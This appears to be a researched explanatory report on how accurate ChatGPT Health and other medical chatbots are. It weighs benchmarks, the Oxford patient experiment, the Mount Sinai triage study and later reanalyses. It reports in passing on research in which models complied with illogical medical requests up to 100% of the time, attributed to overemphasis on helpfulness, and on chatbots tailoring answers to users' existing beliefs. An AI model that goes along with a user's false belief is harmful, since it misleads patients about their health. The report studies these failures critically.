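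Much of ChatGPT for Clinicians' overall lead over physicians came from writing and documentation, where it scored twice as high (64.1 against 32.1). Its lead on diagnosis and treatment questions was much smaller (51.0 against 42.7). Ordinary GPT-5.4 also scored about 51 on those questions, so the clinician version added little where it would matter most to a patient.

The Decoder reported that, before the launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Both this figure and the score of 59 come from OpenAI, but the gap between them shows how much a score depends on the difficulty of the questions. The score of 59 also doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong.

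HealthBench Professional also leaves out much of what matters for ChatGPT Health. Its questions come from clinicians, who know which facts are relevant and what to call them. The test doesn't cover work inside a health record system, and it can't measure whether patients got better.

OpenAI built the test, ran its own models on it and used one of them as the grader. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the company chose tasks that its own models found difficult, which should lower their scores more than competitors' scores, and it published the data so that others can check the results.

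The automated grading is a more serious concern. When Buckley and colleagues had three leading models grade the same medical answers with the same instructions, the average scores differed by as much as 17 points on one task, slightly more than the gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians. But they found no sign that models favored their own answers, and HealthBench Professional's narrow criteria may be easier to apply consistently.

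A comparison from June is more relevant to the public. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and web access, and had a separate panel compare their answers with the models'. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it missed warning signs or failed to ask for context less often than they did. OpenAI also reported that the share of real health answers its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the share itself, so it's unclear how many errors remain.

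### The studies that found many faulty answers

Several studies published in 2026 seem to contradict all this. The most widely quoted result, from *BMJ Open*, is that half of chatbots' answers to medical questions were problematic. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), 30% of the 250 answers were "somewhat" problematic and 20% "highly" so.

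Tiller's team wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. One asked how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that there are some. The researchers acknowledged that this approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. They also used the free versions of the chatbots (The New Daily, 2026). The questions were about general health claims rather than what was wrong with a particular patient, so the study provides little evidence about diagnosis. It is better evidence of how chatbots respond when someone asks them to confirm a false belief.

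In the JAMA Network Open study, researchers at Mass General Brigham tested between January and December 2025 how well 21 models, including successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, diagnosed 29 cases based on the Merck Manual, a medical reference book. The models received each case in stages, sometimes starting with only a 30-year-old woman who has abdominal pain. They were wrong 80% of the time with the limited early information but performed well once it was more complete, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*. The researchers attributed the early errors to models settling on one answer too soon, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down.

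The 80% figure made for alarming headlines, but the same study also supports the view that models diagnose well from the full facts.

Weaver's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (25 June 2026) reported on another study, almost certainly the one in Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. Thirty-four students and staff at the university submitted 212 questions about real or imaginary health problems, along with chatbot answers. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. The chatbots did worst in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology.

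The participants could choose between GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, all of which were old by the time the results appeared. The organizers also offered a prize for the answer most likely to cause harm, so some participants were presumably trying to get harmful ones. Penn State put the error rate at roughly double that of human doctors, but the physicians in the study only graded answers and wrote none of their own.

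Nobody appears to have repeated any of these three tests on the models that now run ChatGPT Health.

### Why the results differ

Model age explains only part of the disagreement. On 70 of the New England Journal cases, the older GPT-4 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, and the newer o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time. But OpenAI released o1-preview five months before the BMJ Open researchers tested their chatbots, so the model that beat doctors was older than some of those that failed. That model was also built to reason at length before answering, which free chatbots at the time often didn't do. The plan a person pays for, or the setting they choose, may matter as much as the model's age.

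Leading questions make any model look less accurate. The Philadelphia Inquirer also described research in the journal npj Digital Medicine in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, apparently because developers had put too much emphasis on helpfulness. Doctors who write up cases for diagnostic tests don't try to mislead the model, but a patient who has already decided that a supplement will cure them may do so unintentionally.

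The studies also count errors differently, so it makes little sense to subtract one's error rate from the other's. The BMJ Open study counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Leaving out a caveat could be enough to make an answer problematic. In the Science study, a list of mostly wrong diagnoses got full marks if it included the right one.

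Partial information is probably the most important difference for patients. The JAMA Network Open result, in which models did badly with few facts, is consistent with the Boston emergency cases, where o1 and the physicians were both least accurate on arrival. o1's lead over the physicians was also widest at that point, but those physicians had the same sparse notes. The reported 80% has no doctors' score for comparison.

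## What goes wrong when patients describe their own case

Many doctors think most of the trouble with ChatGPT Health starts when users, without a doctor to choose the questions, have to decide what to tell it and which parts of its reply to act on. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates that the patient's account provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses.

### The Oxford experiment

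The most detailed evidence comes from a University of Oxford experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Most did this for two of ten scenarios. The ten scenarios included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath.

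Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right next step, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could send unlimited messages to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a next step and named every condition they thought relevant. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was also on the doctors'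 list. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the results people got using the same models.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
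| Model alone chose the right next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

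The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right next step. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous", according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The results support this warning only in part. People who used the chatbots were worse at identifying what might be wrong but no worse at deciding where to go for care, which probably matters more for their safety. The study also compared the chatbots with a search engine and a good public health website, and a patient who would otherwise have consulted nothing might have done better with a chatbot.

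The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each, so it's hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. A person with real pain has more reason to be careful and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But real patients may also be frightened, and nobody has written down the relevant facts for them.

### What people left out and what the models didn't ask

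To find out why the models did so much worse with people, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give information gradually. A chatbot may offer an explanation after the first sentence, before the person has given the rest.

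One participant had a scenario about gallstones, hard lumps in the gallbladder that can cause severe pain. The participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details could have pointed to gallstones.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) includes another conversation from the experiment that seems to be about the same scenario. The participant first said only that their tummy hurt. The chatbot sympathized and asked whether they had eaten something that disagreed with them or had been feeling stressed. They replied that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The chatbot suggested that they had eaten too much or too quickly, and asked if they had tried smaller meals or a walk after eating. The participant said they would try that, and the chatbot sent back an empty message.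 When they asked whether they needed to see a GP, it said this was always a good idea for persistent or severe pain.

Bad pain after big meals is typical of gallstones, but the chatbot never mentioned them or asked where the pain was or how many times it had happened. This was still one of the better conversations in the sample, because the chatbot asked something before it suggested a cause.

Amelung and colleagues had two experts rate 12 conversations on a scale designed to assess how medical school applicants talk to patients. The models were mostly polite but did poorly at structuring a conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. None of GPT-4o's four conversations got a positive rating for structure. Because the sample is very small and the researchers deliberately chose long conversations, the ratings can't show how common the problem is.

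One missing detail may sometimes have changed the advice. Two participants asked GPT-4o about a scenario involving a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues treat this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so a doctor would have asked the other participant about it. The model should arguably have treated the other message as urgent anyway, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can be an emergency however it began.

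Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, told NPR that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model" (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

The way participants asked their questions also limited the answers. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which a model can answer correctly without mentioning the more likely cause. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, 2026), a critical article about ChatGPT Health by researchers in Bonn and Vienna, argues that users often frame questions to fit what they already believe and that the model tailors its answers accordingly. Based on research into other chatbots, the article describes this as a risk that ChatGPT Health is likely to amplify, but it didn't test this on the product's users.

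### Correct suggestions that users didn't pick up

Missing information explains only part of the drop in accuracy. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of their conversations with participants, but only about a third of participants named one afterwards. Roughly half of the right suggestions seem to have been lost after the chatbot made them. In percentage points, this loss was larger than the one caused by the conversation itself.

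Inattention by participants is probably not the main reason. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Someone without medical training who reads that a pain could be indigestion or gallstones has little basis for choosing between them, except that indigestion is the more familiar word.

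The study may also somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to be right than a participant who wrote down one or two. But this doesn't explain why the control group beat the chatbot users, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

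The transcripts contained other errors that would make a reply harder to use. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant provided more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, though all the participants were in the UK.

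Some participants judged the answers by how the chatbot came across. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more skeptical, including one who appears to have held back information to test the model's suggestions later. In another conversation, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. So some people without medical training can correct a chatbot when they notice that something is wrong.

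Sina Bari, the surgeon who welcomed ChatGPT Health in January, recommended a medication to a patient who later came back with a ChatGPT conversation that gave it a 45% risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Bari found that the figure came from a narrow group of tuberculosis patients and didn't apply to this patient. He told the story to TechCrunch, and this account is based on the summary in *Doctors see a role for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), published by the Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice.

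The figure may have been accurate for the people in the original research, but a risk applies to a particular group, and the patient needed to know which group this was. A doctor would also immediately find the number suspicious, because very few drugs that gave almost half of their users a lung clot would stay in ordinary use. Most patients don't know what level of risk is normal for a drug, and a precise percentage looks more trustworthy than a vague warning.

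Bari could trace the mistake because the patient showed him the whole conversation. A patient who had simply stopped taking the drug might never have learned of it. The summary doesn't name the drug or reproduce the conversation, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT left out the tuberculosis group or the patient overlooked it.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

OpenAI responded that the Oxford study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems, Riddle reported in March. The study did use an older version: the researchers finished collecting data in October 2024, about 16 months before the paper came out. They also used GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for developers rather than through ChatGPT, which may have behaved somewhat differently even then.

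The researchers accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt this will necessarily help real users. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition almost 95% of the time when it had the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could add little. OpenAI's reply holds only if its newer models are better at getting the facts from users and at making clear which suggestion matters most.

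OpenAI says they are better at the first of these and points to its June comparison with physicians. In response to a different study, about triage, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, according to Medical Economics. But the Oxford participants could also have long conversations, and that option didn't help them much. The model has to ask the right questions without the patient prompting it.

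The direct test would be to repeat the Oxford experiment with OpenAI's current models, but other research from 2026 gives some indirect evidence. In the largest such study, Google's SymptomAI trial, Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two covered the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, such as where the symptom is, when it started, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions.

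The researchers then looked at participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four versions that interviewed people were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let people lead the conversation. Versions that asked standard questions listed the diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

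All five versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, so the improvement came from how the chatbot handled the conversation rather than from a more capable model. The standard questions would also have brought out the details that the participant with the gallstones scenario left out. This is good evidence that unasked questions cause errors and that developers can address those errors without a better model. AMIE, the Google system that interviewed clinic patients before their appointments, also did well when it asked the questions.

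The trial supports OpenAI's reply only if ChatGPT now interviews people in a similar way. Breda and colleagues wrote in May that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation, but they work for one of OpenAI's competitors and did not test ChatGPT. They also scored the chatbot's list of suggestions, not what users believed after reading it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people's failure to pick up correct suggestions, which accounted for the larger loss in the Oxford experiment.

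*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health app, compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions that took people through structured preparation for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, and people who had them more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, though feeling prepared doesn't mean they understood the answer correctly.

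*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) suggests a much smaller problem than the Oxford experiment does. It tested five models on two versions of a patient's message, one realistic and one with minimal wording. The models chose the right level of care only about four or five percentage points less often with the minimal version. When they could answer freely, they were right 72.0% of the time with the realistic version and 68.1% with the minimal one. With a fixed answer format, the figures were 66.1% and 61.2%.

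However, language models wrote those messages under a physician's direction, and simulated patients can be a poor guide to real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. How difficult a scenario was for them also had no relationship to how difficult it was for people. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore conclude that it works well and miss most of the problem.

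### What connected records can and can't add

A connected record could supply some facts that patients leave out, such as medications, past results and diagnoses. It would probably have helped someone like the exhausted new mother in the Oxford scenario, since it would show the recent birth and might include a blood count that pointed to anaemia. It might also have helped Bari's patient, because a record with no sign of tuberculosis would have given the model evidence against the 45% figure.

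A medical record would have helped much less in the other cases, because it can't show that a headache came on suddenly an hour ago or that today's stomach pain is on the right side. It also doesn't contain an examination of the new symptom, such as a doctor pressing on the abdomen to find where it hurts.

Data from a watch or fitness tracker is a partial exception, because it describes the patient's body now. In the SymptomAI trial, Breda and colleagues found that measurements such as heart rate and sleep changed in the days before people reported symptoms that the chatbot diagnosed as a respiratory infection. The links were weaker or absent for many other conditions. The researchers also relied on the chatbot's own diagnoses, so their analysis doesn't show that the data makes a diagnosis more accurate.

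Records can also be incomplete or out of date, so OpenAI advises users to check important details against the original source. Users can correct their medication list during a conversation by saying they have stopped taking a drug. But they have to know that the old entry is there and that it matters, much as they have to know which symptoms to mention.

ChatGPT may answer a question without using the patient's connected record, even if the record is accurate. OpenAI tells users to add "@Health" to a message if ChatGPT doesn't use the connected data when they expect it to. A hospital connection can also expire, or new data may not have arrived yet. Some patients could then be worse off than if they had connected nothing. For example, someone who assumes that ChatGPT already has their blood thinner on record may not mention it when they ask about a painkiller.

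People also ask ChatGPT about someone else's symptoms. The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'* describes a user who wrote that a friend had fainted the night before and had pain in the upper abdomen. ChatGPT began with general information about possible causes. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician who reviewed the conversation, said a doctor would ask how the friend was feeling now. A connected record wouldn't have helped, because it would have been the user's own. OpenAI says the feature is meant for a person's own records. It says anyone who needs to look into someone else's information should use a separate account or a separate project with uploaded files, which a parent with a feverish child at night may well not do.

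## Emergencies judged too mild and minor complaints judged too serious

ChatGPT Health can misjudge urgency by under-triage, advising less urgent care than a case needs, or by over-triage, advising more urgent care than it needs. Riddle reported in March that Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, thinks a chatbot is useful just before or after a doctor's visit but discourages people from using one to triage emergencies.

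Most of the headlines on this subject were based on a study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing the product two days after OpenAI announced it in January. They found it told patients to wait in about half of the emergencies. The figure is correct but comes from only two medical conditions.

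### How 30 cases became 960 responses

The researchers wrote 30 patient cases from 21 areas of medicine, including a sore throat, a growing mole and suspected appendicitis. Each case had two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and the results of an examination and laboratory tests.

Three physicians on the team then decided how urgently each patient needed care. The options were monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. One of the physicians had collected clinical guidelines for every case, and all three used these but chose independently. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Half of the cases had a single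 right answer. For the other half, which included a suspected blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted two neighboring levels of urgency.

The team also varied four details that shouldn't affect the urgency of a clear case. The patient was a man or a woman, and either Black or white. Some messages included a comment from someone else, such as a friend who said it was nothing serious. Some mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance or no transport. These details can be combined in 16 ways, so 60 vignettes gave 960 responses. The researchers entered each message in a new conversation on the ChatGPT Health website between 9 and 11 January.

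The prompt was much stricter than an ordinary question. It required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, pick one of four letters, explain its answer in at most 150 words and state its confidence. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally have responded with a clarifying question first.

### Where 52% and 48% both come from

News accounts gave conflicting error rates. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health failed to send people to the emergency room in 52% of emergencies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) described ChatGPT Health as most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%), but also gave the 52% figure.

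The paper's results show that ChatGPT Health got 48% of emergencies and 35% of non-urgent cases right, so it got 52% and 65% wrong. It is easy to mistake 48% and 35% for error rates because the abstract puts them in a phrase about "the most dangerous failures". The table covers the 30 vignettes with a single right answer.

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
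|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 45 (35.2%) | not possible | 83 (64.8%) |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 (93.0%) | 8 (6.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 (76.9%) | 2 (1.2%) | 35 (21.9%) |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 31 (48.4%) | 33 (51.6%) | not possible |

Most of the errors behind the 65% were mild. ChatGPT Health told most of these patients to see a doctor in the next few weeks when they could have stayed at home, and it sent none of them to the emergency department. It recommended too much care most often for a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, in 31 of 32 responses, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement. The physicians judged that this patient probably had hemorrhoids and could monitor the bleeding at home. Suggesting an appointment for rectal bleeding is not reckless, although many such appointments would take up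 a lot of doctors' time.

Much of the over-triage in the third row came from one patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The physicians diagnosed Bell's palsy, a facial nerve problem that required seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses, presumably because a stroke can look similar.

On the vignettes with two acceptable answers, only 3 of 480 responses recommended less care than the physicians considered safe. But when going to the emergency department and seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours were both acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the slower option 73% of the time.

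### Why it caught strokes but missed worsening asthma

The 64 emergency responses come from two patients, each described in two versions with 16 forms per version. One had worsening asthma, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 responses. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 5 of 32. The asthma patient therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses behind the 52% figure.

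The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the fuller version of the case, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. This is a bad sign because hard breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, and a rising level can mean the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health identified it as an early sign that the patient wasn't "ventilating well", but discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences", and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

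In the ketoacidosis case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes was thirsty, nauseous and urinating often. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 16 times. It failed to do so five times, all when it also had the laboratory results. It correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis, but in some explanations it called normal potassium and kidney results reassuring. The researchers regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency because it can get worse quickly.

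Four of those five misses were among the eight responses about a Black patient, and one was among the eight about a white patient. These numbers are too small to show bias. Across all the urgent and emergency cases, the researchers found no significant difference by race or sex, but they couldn't rule out one large enough to matter.

Girish Nadkarni, the paper's senior author, told Riddle that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but had trouble when there was an "element of time". The evidence on textbook emergencies comes from an extra test on 27 January, after reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies. The team added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent these patients to the emergency department in all 128 responses, though it may have been running on an updated model by then.

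Digital Health's headline, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, therefore makes the finding sound much broader than it was. If the textbook emergencies are included, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. This isn't a good estimate for emergencies in general either, because the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

Test results had a much clearer effect on minor complaints. ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, but in 34% when it also had objective findings. For example, it recommended seeing a doctor for the sore throat in 13 of 16 responses without a strep test, and in none when the message included a negative result. In emergencies, under-triage was slightly more common with objective findings (56%) than without them (47%), but the difference could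 be due to chance.

This matters for connected records, although the researchers typed the results into the message and didn't test connected records. Recent normal results could spare people some needless appointments, but they could also lead ChatGPT Health to underestimate the urgency when a patient is getting worse, as seems to have happened in the ketoacidosis case.

Comments from friends or family had a smaller effect than some reports suggest. In cases with two acceptable answers, the share of responses with changed advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when such comments were included. Only about half of all changes were toward less urgent care, and nearly all the advice stayed within the acceptable range. In the clear cases, the comments didn't significantly affect how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients.

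### The suicide crisis banner

ChatGPT can show a banner saying "Help is available", with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One patient in the main test was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose and was asking for help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood results.

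A reviewer asked whether this was an isolated result, so the team wrote five more cases involving suicidal thoughts. Together with the two from the main test, these gave 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 responses, and it never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes.

The researchers called the pattern "paradoxically inverted", meaning the banner appeared more reliably for people in less danger. Gizmodo reported that Nadkarni described this as surprising and concerning, because someone who talks about exactly how they would harm themselves is usually in more immediate danger.

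The counts show that the banner was erratic, but they are weak evidence that it appeared more often when the risk was lower. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a method in mind (17%) and in 25 of 128 responses to those who didn't (20%). One patient, whose antidepressants had failed, accounted for 23 of those 25. The researchers told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. Still, it is a serious fault for a safeguard to disappear because someone pasted in a normal blood test.

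ChatGPT Health told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24–48 hours every time, even when it didn't show the crisis-line banner. The physicians considered that advice acceptable, but a person can call a crisis line the same night.

A larger test suggests that chatbots usually recognize psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on 112 invented cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The chatbots understated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24–48 hours. In 97% of all their errors, they overstated the urgency.

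The misses resembled the asthma case. The chatbots' responses often identified severe deterioration but justified waiting because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. Otherwise, the pattern was almost the reverse of Mount Sinai's. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed assessment within a week, getting only 20% right, whereas ChatGPT Health did best on moderately urgent cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that the model tends to give middling advice because its training data contains few extreme cases. If so, that tendency doesn't seem to extend to psychiatric cases.

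Weilnhammer and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health or its banner. They also gave the chatbots every relevant fact, in messages that were typically longer than 500 words, which is a lot to expect from someone in a crisis.

### What these rates would mean for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT Health about a symptom. Of these, 20 have an emergency, 400 have a complaint they could safely watch at home, and 580 fall somewhere in between. These numbers are invented, but the error rates come from the Mount Sinai study.

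- Emergencies: 20 × 33/64 ≈ 10 people wrongly told that they can wait a day or two.
- Non-urgent complaints: 400 × 83/128 ≈ 259 people wrongly told to see a doctor.

There would be about 25 needless referrals for every missed emergency. Most of the 259 people referred needlessly would only be told to make an appointment in the next few weeks, while the 10 whose emergencies were missed could be in serious danger. The totals also depend on what people include in their messages.

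| Vignettes used for the rates | Of 20 emergencies, told to wait | Of 400 minor complaints, sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All with one right answer | 10 | 259 |
| Symptoms and history only | 9 | 381 |
| With objective findings added | 11 | 138 |

Someone at home usually has no fresh laboratory results, so the second row may be closer to ordinary use.

The number of missed emergencies in the table is much less certain than it looks, because it is based on the assumption that real emergencies are as hard to recognize as those two patients'. At the 17% rate, which includes textbook emergencies, about three of the 20 people would be told to wait. One of the journal's reviewers argued that people with a true emergency are more likely to call 911 than ask a chatbot. That is probably true of someone who collapses with a stroke. But the people who do ask may mostly be those who, like the asthma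 patient, aren't sure how serious their condition is, which would push the rate back up.

Real users also leave things out, answer follow-up questions and sometimes ignore the advice. The vignettes can't show how these effects balance out.

### OpenAI's objection and the reviewers' criticisms

OpenAI welcomed research on the subject but said the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health or how it is designed to work. In a real conversation, follow-up questions can change how risky a situation looks. The company also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving safety and reliability before a wider release, according to Medical Economics.

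The researchers respond in the paper that their vignettes gave ChatGPT Health clean and complete information. If it missed half of the emergencies under those conditions, they argue, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts real people give. The Oxford experiment, in which people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, supports this argument.

However, the prompt also stopped ChatGPT Health from asking questions. A doctor would want to know whether the asthma patient was still getting worse, and the answer could determine how urgent the case was. In their reply to reviewers, the researchers were more cautious, writing that only a direct test with natural questions could show in which direction the results would differ.

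The reviewers raised similar concerns in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). One thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suspected that a single-letter answer would hide some of the model's hedging. The researchers replied that a fixed format made the scoring reproducible, and added the point to the paper's limitations. The same reviewer noted that varying the details had barely changed the advice, so ChatGPT Health hadn't really faced 960 separate tests. This criticism is especially strong for the emergency figure, because 64 responses about two patients are weak evidence of how the model would advise others.

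At a reviewer's request, the researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was lower when it was wrong. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, too small a difference to help a patient spot a mistake. Weilnhammer and colleagues found much the same with the 15 chatbots they tested, which expressed high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

### What happened when others reran the cases

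Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. They report in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the models gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on the same messages.

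On the four emergency vignettes, the result depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

- With the original prompt, they under-triaged 17% of responses.
- When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%.
- With the same rewritten cases but a single letter for an answer, it was 21%.

The free answers scored worst here, although OpenAI's objection might suggest that a model would do better without the rigid format. Much of the gap comes from the scoring. For the asthma patient with only symptoms listed, the models typically said to be seen within hours, at urgent care or the emergency department. The scale had no level for that, so the graders, also language models, recorded it as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. A patient who followed the models' advice would have been much safer than the score indicates.

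Six in ten of the free answers also depended on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading, but the test ended before the patient could reply. The Macquarie team considers a test with scripted patient replies the most important experiment still to be done.

An earlier version of the Macquarie paper, based on the team's own cases, made the stronger claim that the test format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. There, GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 tries when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The Mount Sinai cases gave the opposite result, and the team narrowed its conclusion. The format clearly changes the models' scores, but neither format consistently raises them.

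The retest also raises doubts about the asthma case, because a physician who checked some of the responses for the Macquarie team did not think the patient clearly needed the emergency department. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but 28 of the 33 missed emergencies count as misses only if the three are right. Doctors often disagree about such judgments. In the psychiatric study, any two of the 50 clinicians who rated the cases chose the same level only 63% of the time.

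### Whether newer models do better

The Mount Sinai team tested a version of GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI had replaced before the July launch. OpenAI's evidence that its newer models do better is the June comparison with physicians and its July claim that these models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time.

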